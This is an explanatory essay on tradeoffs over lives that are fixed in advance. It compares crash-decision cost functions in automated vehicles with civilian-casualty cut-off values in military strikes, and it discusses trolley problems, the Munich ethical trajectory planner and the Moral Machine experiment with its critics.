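# Tradeoffs over lives fixed in advance: crash decisions in automated vehicles and collateral damage estimates in war

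## What it means to fix a tradeoff over lives in advance

Automated driving and war both involve choices that protect some people and expose others to death or injury, and in both, people make part of the choice in advance. Engineers write or train the software that determines how a driverless car moves when it can no longer avoid a collision. Military staff estimate how many civilians a strike will kill and compare the estimate with a number their superiors issued beforehand. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers disagree about whether making these choices in advance differs morally from leaving them to a driver or an officer on the spot.

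Two invented cases show the parallel. In the first, a driverless car is carrying one passenger, who is reading, along a city street. A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, too close for the car to brake in time. If the car stays in its lane, it hits the pedestrian. If it swerves, it heads towards a cyclist in the next lane, who may or may not get clear. The passenger cannot help, so the software chooses whether to swerve. Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, cites simulator experiments in which distracted drivers needed up to 40 seconds to regain awareness of the traffic around them, while a typical accident allows one or two.

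An army's intelligence staff locate an enemy commander in a residential building. Families live on the floors above and below him. The staff expect a strike to kill several of these civilians and to disrupt an attack that the commander is organising. An officer can order the strike, postpone it or cancel it. Months earlier, the officer's superiors set a cut-off value, which is the number of expected civilian casualties above which the decision must go to a higher authority.

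### What people settle early and what they leave open

A pre-set tradeoff is a rule, weight or limit that people fix before the event to determine how to weigh harm to some people against harm to others or against a goal. Judgment in the moment is a decision by a person who faces the particular case and can still choose otherwise. Examples include a driver who sees a pedestrian and swerves, even if the decision is a poor one, and an officer who calls off a strike after learning that a ground-floor nursery is open that morning.

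Even a fully automated car settles some things during the crash. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, pointed out that the car interprets its sensor data as the crash develops, while its response follows from logic "developed and coded months or years ago". The software estimates then how likely each movement is to injure the pedestrian or the cyclist, but its programmers decided long before how to weigh the two injuries against each other, without knowing who would be in the road.

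The officer's cut-off value leaves more to human judgment. It determines who decides, but that person, whether the officer or a general several levels up, still has to weigh the expected deaths against the gain from killing the enemy commander. A tradeoff fixed in advance can therefore replace judgment in the moment or only determine who exercises it.

### Four forms of pre-set tradeoff

A weight is a number that sets how much one kind of harm, or harm to one party, counts in the cost function, the formula the software uses to score each possible movement. In Goodall's simple version, the software multiplies the severity of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the products for each movement and looks for the lowest total. Goodall thought the probabilities were the hardest part technically and the severities the hardest part morally, because someone has to put death, injury and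 property damage on a single scale. If the programmers count the same injury equally for the pedestrian and the cyclist, the car moves towards whichever of them is likely to be hurt less, but it may turn the other way if they give one of the two more weight. Lin stressed that people have to stipulate these numbers, and ideally agree on them, because engineers cannot discover them by measurement.

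A numerical limit works as a threshold. Suppose the officer's cut-off value is ten. The officer can decide on a strike estimated to kill eight civilians, but must refer one estimated to kill twelve to a superior. The limit's effect does not grow gradually with the number of expected deaths, as a weight's would. The officer decides whether the estimate is two or eight, although six more people are likely to die in the second case.

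A prohibition rules out an act, or a reason for acting, whatever the balance of harm. Lin's example is a car that must strike either an eight-year-old girl or an eighty-year-old grandmother. Some people would spare the girl because she has more of her life ahead of her. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers commits its members to avoid age discrimination, and Lin concluded that a programmer who follows its code may not use age to choose. This removes one reason for choosing but does not determine whom the car should hit. Lin considered two alternatives and found both troubling, because hitting both people takes an extra life and choosing at random ignores reasons that might be good. Similarly, in war, the ban on making civilians the object of attack forbids a strike aimed at the families in the building but does not settle whether the officer may strike the commander when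 some of the families will die.

The remaining form is a policy, or mapping from situations to actions, learned from data. Engineers can train a neural network to turn camera images into steering and braking, using recordings of human driving or rewards for good driving in simulation. Nobody writes down how to weigh a pedestrian against a cyclist, but the network will still steer one way or the other, and its training has largely shaped that response before the car leaves the factory. Engineers have to infer the tradeoff by running the network through many staged crashes. Goodall foresaw roughly this development when he proposed that carmakers start with explicit rational rules and introduce artificial intelligence later.

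A manufacturer may hope to avoid all four forms by building a car that only tries not to crash. *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* points out that such a car has no way to choose among harms once every path is likely to injure someone. The car will still take some path, and if its default is to brake hard and stay in the lane, the danger always falls on the pedestrian and never on the cyclist. That default is also a tradeoff fixed in advance, even if the engineers adopted it to avoid ethical questions. Lin also mentions that on wet roads or in tailgating traffic, a sudden stop can cause a worse collision than steering round the obstacle.

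### The trolley problem

Most discussions of these choices borrow from a thought experiment in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, by the British philosopher Philippa Foot (1967). Foot began with a pilot who can steer a crashing aeroplane towards a less inhabited area, then replaced the pilot with the driver of a runaway tram. Five men are working on the track ahead and one man on a side track, and the driver can only choose between the tracks. Foot compared the driver with a judge who could stop a murderous riot, and save five hostages, by having an innocent man executed. Most people think that the driver should steer towards the one man and that the judge must not frame anybody, although each choice exchanges one life for five. Foot argued that the driver should injure as few people as possible because he will injure somebody whatever he does. The judge would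 injure one person in order to help others, and Foot held that the duty to help is weaker than the duty not to injure.

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson found cases that this explanation does not cover. *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) describes one called Bystander at the Switch, in which the driver has fainted and a passer-by can divert the trolley. Diverting it would kill one person, while doing nothing would only let five die, so on Foot's account the passer-by should leave the switch alone. Thomson thought that he may throw it. In Fat Man, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into its path, and everyone Thomson asked rejected this. She proposed that a person may turn an existing threat from many people towards fewer if the means do not themselves violate a serious right of those few. Pushing a man off a bridge violates such a right, but turning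 a trolley does not in itself violate anyone's rights.

Foot's tram case appeared in an article about abortion, in the year that Britain legalised it, and Edmonds (2025), in *Thought experiment 10*, traces how the dilemma spread beyond academic philosophy and became a meme. Writers on driverless cars took it up because a car in an unavoidable crash seems to face the tram driver's choice almost literally. Goodall adapted a case from the writer Gary Marcus in which a bus veers into the car's lane on a two-lane bridge, and the car can drive off the bridge, hit the bus head-on or try to squeeze past. Writers on weapons asked the related questions of whether a machine may kill a few people to save many, and whether rules can cover such cases at all. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) used deliberately artificial situations to attack confident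 claims about coding moral rules into weapons, on the ground that a single contrived counterexample can refute a general claim. Lin similarly defended invented crashes by comparing them to experiments that send spiders into orbit, where spiders do not live, to learn how gravity affects their webs.

The trolley analogy has doubters. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) holds that trolley cases offer nothing new to ethical theory or to the programming of vehicles. Nyholm (2018), surveying the debate on crash algorithms, treated the comparison as something to examine before relying on it. Foot's article gives one reason for caution. She observed that the man on the side track might in reality find a foothold and survive, but she deliberately set this uncertainty aside to isolate a principle. The driverless car and the officer, however, work with probabilities throughout.

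The trolley stories also leave out the feature that matters most here, a decision made in advance, because the driver and the bystander decide on the spot. Thomson did include one variant with an advance commitment. A mayor invites hospital patients to picnic on a disused track and guarantees that no trolley will ever turn onto it. Later, a trolley threatens five workmen on the main line while one patient is eating lunch on the disused track and the mayor is standing beside the switch. Thomson thought the mayor clearly may not turn the trolley, because the patient relied on the promise, and was surprised that some people disagreed. The example suggests that an earlier announcement can change what is permissible later, even when the same number of lives is at stake.

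### Writers who compared the two machines

The military debate came first. Goodall noted in 2014 that most research on moral machines concerned either military uses or machine intelligence in general, and that hardly anyone had discussed unavoidable car crashes. The same year, Lin remarked that software for choosing what to hit "seems an awful lot like a targeting algorithm", a line that appears in Stanford CIS's *You or the pedestrian*. His 2016 chapter developed the point with the example of two motorcyclists, one wearing a helmet. A car that minimises expected injury would swerve into the rider with the helmet, who is more likely to survive, and so would single out a class of people because they take care.

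In *Similar Ethical Dilemmas for Autonomous Weapon Systems and Autonomous Self-Driving Cars*, the law professors Anderson and Waxman (2015) argued that self-driving cars raise dilemmas similar to those that trouble critics of autonomous weapons. They thought the new element in driving was that programming lets people make life-and-death decisions in advance, including decisions that a driver would be unable or unwilling to make. American tort law, for instance, does not require a driver to crash into a wall and die to spare a bus full of children, but a programmer could build that sacrifice into the car. Anderson and Waxman expected that if the public came to trust automated driving, later generations would demand similar technology in war to reduce its harms, depending on how well the systems worked.

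Parkinson (2018), in *Autonomy Is the New Black*, a student paper at the Canadian Forces College, found that people who wrote about automated cars mostly asked how to program them ethically, while people who wrote about autonomous weapons asked whether anyone should build them. Parkinson attributed the difference partly to purpose, since designers intend a car to avoid harm and a weapon to inflict it.

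These comparisons mostly concern autonomous weapons, which *Warfare* (2026) defines as weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without human intervention. The strike on the residential building does not require such a weapon. People choose the target, estimate the deaths and give the order, but a number set in advance still governs part of the decision. Whether to fix a tradeoff in advance is therefore a separate question from whether a machine should carry it out.

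### How the two cases differ

Moral and legal judgments about the strike depend on whether a person intends a harm or only foresees it. Under Foot's definition, people intend their aims and the means they use to achieve them, and merely foresee the other effects they know will follow. The officer intends the enemy commander's death and foresees the residents' deaths, while the car's programmers foresee injuries to pedestrians and cyclists but aim at none of them.

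In the law of war, the rule of proportionality applies to foreseen civilian deaths. It forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.

| | The driverless car | The strike on the building |
|---|---|---|
| Does the danger already exist? | Yes. The car is already moving towards the pedestrian, and the software can only reduce the danger or turn it on someone else. | Not for the residents. The strike would create the danger to them. |
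| Is holding back possible? | No. Braking in a straight line still hits the pedestrian. | Usually. The officer can wait or cancel, and may lose the target. |
| Who benefits? | The person whom the movement spares. The passenger benefits from the journey itself. | The attacking side, and anyone whom the enemy commander would have harmed. |
| How much time is there? | One or two seconds during the event, and months or years for the programmers. | Minutes if the commander is about to leave, perhaps weeks if he stays. His enemies set the cut-off value earlier. |

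The entries describe typical versions of the two cases, and the details of a particular case can change them. If the enemy commander is about to order the shelling of a town, other civilians are already in danger, and not attacking may lead to deaths there. The car cannot avoid the choice in the last two seconds, but its programmers could have made it drive more slowly past parked vans.

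## How a vehicle's software distributes the risk of a crash

The motion planner is the part of an automated car's software that chooses the car's next movement, many times a second. It does this when the car is keeping its lane or pulling away from a traffic light, and also in the last second before a collision, when a pedestrian has stepped out from behind a van. Published designs differ in detail, but many follow the same steps.

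The planning software generates candidate movements, each consisting of a path and a speed at every point along it. One candidate might keep the car in its lane under full braking, while another brakes less and steers left. The software then predicts where everyone nearby will be over the next few seconds. A pedestrian might freeze, run on or step back, so the software usually predicts a spread of positions around the most likely one. It calculates the probability of a collision from the overlap between this spread and the car's planned position. It also estimates how severe each person's injuries would be, mainly from the speeds, the masses and the angle of impact. It combines these estimates into one score per candidate, and the car begins to carry out the candidate with the lowest score. The software repeats the process a fraction of a second later with new sensor data.

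In its simplest form, the score is a weighted sum:

cost of a movement = w₁p₁H₁ + w₂p₂H₂ + … + wₙpₙHₙ

Each term is for one person. In it, p is the probability that the movement leads to a collision involving that person, H is the severity of the harm on a scale from 0 to 1, and w is the weight that the engineers chose in advance. The product of p and H is the person's expected harm.

### A worked example

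Take the pedestrian, the cyclist and the passenger again, with invented figures for their expected harm.

| Movement | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Passenger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in the lane | 0.18 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Swerve | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.22 |

If everyone has a weight of 1, the car brakes, because total expected harm is 0.19 if it brakes and 0.22 if it swerves. If the engineers instead want to protect whoever is worst off, the car swerves, because swerving lowers the greatest expected harm to any one person from 0.18 to 0.10. The rules lead to different choices even though both treat the three people alike and use the same estimates.

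The two people outside the car have a combined expected harm of 0.18 whichever way it moves, so the difference between the totals comes entirely from the passenger, whose expected harm is 0.03 lower if the car brakes. A planner that left the passenger out of the sum would rate the two movements equally. The engineers could also reverse the result by giving the pedestrian any weight above 1.3.

The result also depends on how accurate the software's estimates are. Suppose the pedestrian's 0.18 comes from a 30 percent chance of a collision with a severity of 0.6. If the true chance were 35 percent, the pedestrian's expected harm would rise to 0.21 and the two totals would be about equal. An error of five percentage points is therefore enough to remove the reason for braking, and the software is making this prediction about a person who has been visible for less than a second.

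"Worst off" can also mean the person who could suffer the most severe injury, however unlikely. Suppose the cyclist's expected harm of 0.10 comes from a 12.5 percent chance of a collision with a severity of 0.8, because the car would still be moving fast. Swerving then minimizes the expected harm to the person at greatest risk, but it also allows the most severe single injury. Engineers who wanted to prevent that injury would make the car brake.

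### A planner that combines several principles

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) combines several such rules in one cost function. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in 2023.

To estimate severity, they calculated how much a collision would change each party's speed. The lighter party's speed changes more. By their formula, a 1,500-kilogram car that hits a standing 75-kilogram pedestrian at 36 kilometres an hour changes the pedestrian's speed by about 34 kilometres an hour and its own by less than 2. They then used American crash records to relate the change in speed to the chance of a serious injury, which serves as H, with separate curves for people inside vehicles and people on foot or on bicycles. They left out property damage and personal characteristics such as age and gender, and declined to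 decide whether death is worse than a lifelong disabling injury. Goodall had thought the severities were the hardest part morally, and the Munich scale avoids much of that difficulty by grading every outcome by its likelihood of serious injury.

Before scoring the candidate movements, the planner sorts them into four levels of validity. One test is whether a movement exceeds a numerical limit on risk. The planner may choose a movement that does only if no better-ranked one exists. In the paper's example, overtaking a cyclist would be too risky, so the car stays behind. If at least one candidate is fully valid, the planner scores comfort and progress towards the destination as well as risk. Otherwise, it scores risk alone.

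The risk score combines four terms. The first, which the paper calls the Bayes principle, is the average expected harm to everyone involved. The second, the equality term, is the average gap in expected harm between each pair of people. The third follows the philosopher John Rawls in giving priority to the worst off. It is the greatest severity of harm that anyone could suffer, whatever its probability. In the worked example, these three terms have the following values.

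| Term | Brake in the lane | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Average expected harm | 0.063 | 0.073 |
| Average gap between people | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Greatest possible severity | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Severity without probability is much larger than the other terms and would dominate the sum. Geisslinger and colleagues therefore raised it to a power, which shrinks any number below 1, but they did not fix the power. If all three terms have equal weight, a power of 10 gives about 0.19 for braking and 0.22 for swerving, so the car brakes. A power of 20 gives about 0.18 for braking and 0.12 for swerving, so the car swerves. The choice of power can therefore determine whom the car endangers.

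The fourth term, responsibility, gives less weight to harm to people who helped create the danger. The software works out where each road user could physically and lawfully go, and attributes a collision outside those areas to whoever broke the rules. It also assigns every motor vehicle a small share of responsibility based on its mass, because heavy vehicles create most of the danger on the road. If the pedestrian had crossed unlawfully and the software halved the weight of harm to him, the simple totals in the worked example would become 0.10 for braking and 0.18 for swerving. The designers wanted to discourage people from running in front of cars that they know will stop. They never let the reduction reach 100 percent, since the car would then ignore that person's safety. They conceded that moral responsibility is more complicated, because a careless pedestrian differs from one who is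 running for his life.

The tests compared this planner with a "selfish" one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a "standard" one, which did not consider risk. All three drove through 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. Judging by the 100 highest risk values for each group of road users, the ethical planner put pedestrians and cyclists at much lower risk than the selfish one did, and the car at only slightly higher risk. The ethical planner was likely to do well on this measure, however, because it minimises risk as calculated by the same model. In the simulated collisions, which are a more independent check, the ethical and selfish planners caused similar harm to people outside the car. The researchers attributed the discrepancy to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents.

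The researchers left the responsibility term out of the tests because the simulated traffic did not react to the car. They weighted the principles equally for testing but did not propose weights for real use, which they thought should come from a social consensus. The university said that the planner had run only in simulation and that road tests with a research vehicle would follow (TUM, 2023).

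### Can the principles work together?

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, criticised the planner in the same journal. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, summarise the objection as a claim that the Munich team took some of its principles out of context and that these may directly oppose each other in certain situations. The worked example supports the claim about conflict, since the average favours braking and the equality term favours swerving. Conflict alone does not invalidate the planner, because weights can settle it. But ethical theory gave the Munich team principles without their relative weights, and equal weights are as much a choice as any others.

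Tolksdorf and colleagues objected instead that planners assess risk only from the car's side. A car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in may detect that it has enough room, but the other driver has not seen it coming. A collision may also injure one party much more than the other. They held that the Munich planner accounts for neither difference. This seems too strong about severity, since the Munich formula gives the pedestrian and the car very different changes in speed. Their point about what other road users can predict is new.

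Their planner can minimise the estimated risk to the car, the estimated risk to other road users, or the average of the two, which they call collective risk. They tested it in 683 simulated scenarios of turning at a T-junction, merging and driving on an American highway. Compared with minimising the car's own risk, minimising collective risk raised the car's risk score by 7.5 to 8.7 percent and lowered other road users' scores by 8.4 to 22.3 percent. Minimising only the others' risk gave the worst overall result, because it put the car in much more danger without consistently making anyone else much safer.

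At a T-junction, the car that minimised its own risk turned before another vehicle arrived, while the car that minimised collective risk waited. In a merging scenario, the collective version took a narrow gap when it estimated that the other drivers could predict its movement, and slowed down for a larger gap when it estimated that they could not. The researchers had to set by hand how well the others could predict the car, because models of this are still rudimentary, and the other vehicles again did not react. Averaging the two scores gives both sides of every possible collision equal weight, which is also a tradeoff fixed in advance.

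### Tradeoffs that nobody wrote down

Equal weights do not guarantee equal protection, because the software can only count the people it detects. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, notes that children are harder for sensors to detect because they are small, and that a detection system trained on too few examples of a group will recognise its members less reliably. If the software misses a child beside the pedestrian, the child adds nothing to the score, whatever its weight. Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz but wrote in a personal capacity, adds that current systems cannot reliably recognise age or gender and cannot always count the people in a group. Rules for sparing the young or the larger group therefore depend on information that the car may not have.

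Learned policies, also called end-to-end planners, contain no written weights to inspect. A network that imitates recordings of human drivers adopts the distances those drivers kept, and because the recordings contain few collisions, they give it few examples of what to do just before one. When engineers train a network by reward in simulation, they do set penalties, perhaps a larger one for hitting a pedestrian than for scraping a parked car. These penalties act as weights during training, but afterwards they survive only through their effect on the network's parameters, and the network may not reproduce the intended ratio between them in situations that training rarely covered.

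Engineers can regain some control by having the network generate several possible movements and using a conventional cost function to select one. Otherwise they can only judge the network by testing it, and Hölzer thinks such testing would need a precise definition of ethically acceptable behaviour, which does not yet exist.

### Speed, distance and ordinary driving

Unavoidable crashes are rare, but the planner distributes risk on every journey. Passing the parked vans in the opening case, a car that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 16 metres to stop from 50 kilometres an hour and about 7 metres from 30. If a pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead, the slower car stops in time and the faster one hits the pedestrian at about 30 kilometres an hour. Along a 200-metre street, the higher speed saves the passenger roughly ten seconds. Whoever chose how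 much weight the planner gives to progress traded those seconds against the danger to pedestrians, long before any particular pedestrian appeared.

Lateral distance also distributes risk. When a car overtakes a cyclist while a lorry approaches, moving half a metre to the left gives the cyclist more room but brings the passenger closer to the lorry. Staying behind the cyclist protects both but takes longer. TUM Institute for Ethics in AI's *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly* describes such decisions about when to brake and how much distance to keep as implicit choices about who bears more risk.

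A car cannot avoid the tradeoff by refusing all risk, because it would then hardly move in traffic. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. Geisslinger and colleagues observe that speed limits and safe-distance rules already set an accepted level of risk for human drivers. Their maximum acceptable risk would replace this implicit level with an explicit number that people could debate.

### Do trolley cases describe driving?

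The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids (2016) argued in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* that the analogy between programming a car for crashes and the trolley problem fails in important ways. Besides the differences in timing and certainty, they pointed out that the person at the switch decides alone, while many people help program a car. The trolley problem also leaves out who caused the danger, which matters a great deal after a road accident.

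Johannes Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, doubted that the cases could arise in a useful form, because the car would need enough control to choose its victim but too little to avoid hitting anyone. He recommended studying mundane situations, such as approaching a pedestrian crossing with a poor view or turning left across oncoming traffic. The parked vans are one such situation.

Geoff Keeling (2020), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, replied that trolley cases can inform the programming of cars even if no car ever faces one. They isolate a moral consideration, such as whether the number of victims matters, so that people can judge it without distraction. Real crashes that differ from trolley cases involve further considerations, but this does not make the isolated one irrelevant.

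The formula for expected harm helps show where this disagreement lies. A trolley case sets every probability to 0 or 1, leaving only the question of how to compare harms to different people. Keeling's defence holds for that question. But the same simplification removes another question that a planner faces constantly, which is how a small chance of a grave injury compares with a large chance of a slight one. Someone who answered every trolley case would still not know whether to use the average, the equality term or the greatest possible severity in the example above. Hölzer makes a related criticism of Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair's 2025 book, *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, which defends trolley cases as a laboratory of the mind and sets probabilities aside, but then advises regulators that probabilities matter.

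Hölzer argues that braking should be the default in a crash. Swerving takes the car into places where its predictions are less reliable, and leaving the road adds the dangers of poor grip, rollover and unseen obstacles. He cites United Nations Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, which permits an evasive manoeuvre only if it is at least as safe for everyone as braking, causes no collision with another road user in the predicted path and does not force a vehicle in the target lane to brake at an unmanageable rate. The swerve towards the cyclist is unlikely to meet these conditions. He also notes that Thomson changed her mind in 2008 and no longer thought that the bystander may divert the trolley.

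Braking in the lane is easy to justify as long as the estimates for swerving are poor. It is harder to justify as a general principle, because it leaves the danger with whoever is in front of the car. Hölzer replies that trolley-like situations on the road would mostly result from somebody's unlawful behaviour, and that law-abiding people nearby should not bear the harm. But a pedestrian hidden by a van may have broken no rule. Regulation 157 was also drafted for roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, so its conditions do not necessarily suit a city street.

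### What the makers say

People in the industry tend to reject the premise of the trolley case. Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026) quotes David Twohig, a former director at the American robotaxi company Waymo, who told journalists that philosophers discuss such dilemmas and engineers do not, because engineers design the car never to react too late and so never to reach one. The article adds that Volvo Autonomous Solutions, which develops self-driving vehicles, also disputes the premise. Avoiding these dilemmas is a sensible design aim, since slowing down past parked vans prevents more harm than any swerve. But the claim that cars will never face one is too strong, because a pedestrian can step out closer than the stopping distance of any car moving at a useful speed.

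Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, was more candid about the remaining risk. In October 2025 she said that society would accept a fatal robotaxi crash as part of a broader tradeoff for safer roads, according to Slashdot's *Society Will Accept a Death Caused By a Robotaxi, Waymo Co-CEO Says* (2025). Streetsblog USA's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) objected that she was prepared to exchange one death for another, and asked why policy should not aim for streets where nobody dies. Mawakana was comparing total deaths with and without robotaxis, which is a different tradeoff from choosing between two people in front of one car. But if fatal crashes still happen, the software will probably be able to choose how the car moves in the last second before some of them.

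At a United States Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that over more than 100 million miles the company's system had been ten times less likely than human drivers in the same areas to be in a crash causing serious injury or worse. SlashGear's *Tesla And Waymo Push Back On Robotaxi Critics* (2026) also reports that senators questioned him about Waymo cars failing to yield to school buses in Austin at least 24 times in a year. The tenfold figure is Waymo's own, and we cannot tell from a lower total how the remaining risk is divided between passengers and people outside the car. At the same hearing, Tesla's vice president of vehicle engineering, Lars Moravy, said Tesla would accept responsibility for any "software error" that caused an incident. In the worked example, though, the software can injure the cyclist without any error, by correctly applying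 the weights its makers chose.

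## The Moral Machine experiment and what public preferences can settle

Geisslinger and colleagues hoped to take the weights for their planner from a social consensus. The largest attempt to find out what the public wants is the Moral Machine, an online game that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and several other universities launched in June 2016. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million players in 233 countries and territories.

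### How the game worked

Each player saw a driverless car whose brakes had suddenly failed and chose whether it should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. Each group had one to five characters from a set of 20, which included a baby, a pregnant woman, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. In one example, staying on course kills three elderly people crossing against the signal, and swerving kills the man, woman and boy in the car. Players answered the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on one of the two outcomes.

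The game varied nine features. Six concerned the characters: species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The other three were which group would survive if the car stayed on course, whether one group was riding in the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Each session had 13 dilemmas, two for each character feature and one entirely random. Because the software varied the features independently, the researchers could separate the effect of age from that of crossing illegally.

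Players had no time limit, and the researchers discarded only answers that took more than 30 minutes. The game therefore put people in the position of a programmer calmly deciding what a car should do, rather than a driver with a second to react. Its results provide evidence about tradeoffs set in advance, but little evidence about judgment in the moment.

### Reading the effects

The researchers measured each feature by its average marginal component effect. This is the average change in the probability that players spare a group when one feature of the group changes and the other features vary at random.

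Suppose players see 200 dilemmas in which they must spare either a young group or an elderly one. In 100 of them the young are crossing legally, and players spare them 90 times. In the other 100 the young are crossing against the signal, and players spare them 60 times. Players have spared the young in 150 of the 200 dilemmas, or 75 percent, and the elderly in 25 percent. The effect of age is 0.75 minus 0.25, or 0.50. The experiment's actual figure was 0.49, so players spared the younger group in about three dilemmas out of four.

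The average hides the difference between the two kinds of crossing. It can also hide disagreement, since an effect near zero may mean that players ignored a feature or that two equally large groups had opposite preferences about it. An effect is also not a weight, because a planner's engineers need to know how heavily to count harm to an elderly person relative to the same harm to a child, and they cannot get that from a probability of 75 percent.

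bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, give rounded versions of most of the human effects, which vary slightly within their paper.

| Whom players tended to spare | Difference in probability |
|---|---|
| Humans over pets | about 0.6 |
| More characters over fewer | about 0.6 |
| The young over the elderly | 0.49 |
| People crossing legally over people crossing illegally | 0.3 to 0.4 |
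| People of higher status over people of lower status | about 0.3 |
| The fit over the less fit | about 0.2 |
| Women over men | about 0.1 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | about 0.1 |

The weakest of the nine preferences was a slight one for letting the car stay on course. Among individual characters, players most often spared the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman. A girl's probability of being spared was 0.15 higher than an adult's, while a criminal was spared less often than a dog. Nearly half a million players also answered questions about their age, gender, education, income, politics and religion. None of these traits split players into groups with opposite preferences. For instance, men and women both tended to spare women, though women did so more strongly.

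### Differences between countries

Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 players by how similar their nine effects were, and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with a history of French influence.

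Players in the Eastern cluster had a much weaker preference for sparing the young and people of high status. Players in the Southern cluster had a stronger preference for sparing both groups, as well as women and the physically fit, but a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. Support for sparing lawful pedestrians was about the same in all clusters.

Countries differ mostly in how strong these preferences are. According to *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026), Japan had the weakest preference of all 130 countries for sparing the larger group, with an effect of 0.374. Even so, Japanese players spared the larger group about two times in three. A manufacturer could therefore program a car to prefer the larger group without contradicting the majority in any of these countries. But a single worldwide set of exact weights would match few countries,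 and national sets would make the same car treat an elderly pedestrian differently on either side of a border.

### Cars that people approve of but would not buy

Moral Machine players chose what cars in general should do, but were not asked whether they would ride in one. Three of the researchers, Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, had already studied that question in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015, published in *Science* in 2016). In all their studies, participants thought it morally better for a car to sacrifice its passengers to save a greater number of pedestrians. They were less keen to buy such a car, especially when they imagined family members riding in it. They also disapproved of regulations requiring such cars, and said they would be less likely to buy an automated car under such a rule.

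The researchers called this a social dilemma because each buyer does best if their own car protects its passengers while everyone else's protects pedestrians. If all buyers act on this, nobody gets the traffic that most of them approve of. In terms of a cost function, the participants endorsed equal weights for everyone but wanted to buy a car that gave them a higher weight. A government could require equal weights, but if automated cars crash less often than human drivers, the rule may cause more deaths than it prevents by discouraging people from buying them.

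These were stated intentions about cars that nobody could yet buy. Still, the same people answered differently as moral judges and as customers, which makes it hard to speak of a single public preference that engineers could look up. It is not obvious which answer a regulator should use.

### The missing option to treat people equally

The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray objected that the Moral Machine could hardly detect a wish for equality, because every dilemma made players choose whom to kill. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), they put simpler questions to 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. Some had to say, for example, whether cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. Others could also answer that cars should treat the two groups equally.

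Of those who had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7 percent saved women, but when equal treatment was an option, 97.9 percent preferred it. About 80 percent wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer. In another study, 89.9 percent of 993 Americans preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people, to one that also considered age, gender and status.

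The 87.7 percent figure depends heavily on the form of the question. An effect of 0.1 in the Moral Machine means that players spared women in roughly 55 percent of the relevant dilemmas. When people were asked to set a rule for every car, a large majority chose to spare women, probably because even a slight leaning decides the answer when the only alternative is to prefer men. Neither result shows that people want cars to take gender into account.

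Awad and colleagues replied in the same issue of *Nature* that players who thought age should not count could have chosen on other grounds, and that the effect of age would have disappeared if millions had done so. They also criticised Bigman and Gray's wording, because the first two answers contained the word "kill" and the answer about equality did not, although a car that treats people equally still kills somebody. Bigman and Gray had tried a less flattering version of the equality answer with 843 Americans, in which the car decided whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equal treatment fell by at least 16 percentage points on half of the questions. It was still 92.6 percent for gender, 88.8 percent for fitness and 84.7 percent for status, but 53.1 percent now wanted the car to favour people who obeyed the law.

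The reply also drew on unpublished data from the game. After 13 dilemmas, players could set a slider for each feature, with equal treatment at the midpoint, and 585,531 of them moved at least one. The most common setting still favoured one side on age, lawfulness, species and number, but was equal treatment on gender and fitness. The results differed most on social status, where players had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but mostly chose equal treatment on the slider.

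The slider responses are weaker evidence than such a large sample would normally provide. Each slider started near the preference that the software had estimated from the player's own choices, and the player had just decided who should die in 13 dilemmas. The researchers found the same pattern among sliders that players had moved, which only partly resolves the concern. But the two teams disagree less than their exchange implies. In both data sets, most people reject ranking by gender, fitness or status when given that option. The teams disagree about age, where the methods give opposite results, and about pedestrians who break the law, where the result changes with the wording.

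### Certain deaths and volunteer players

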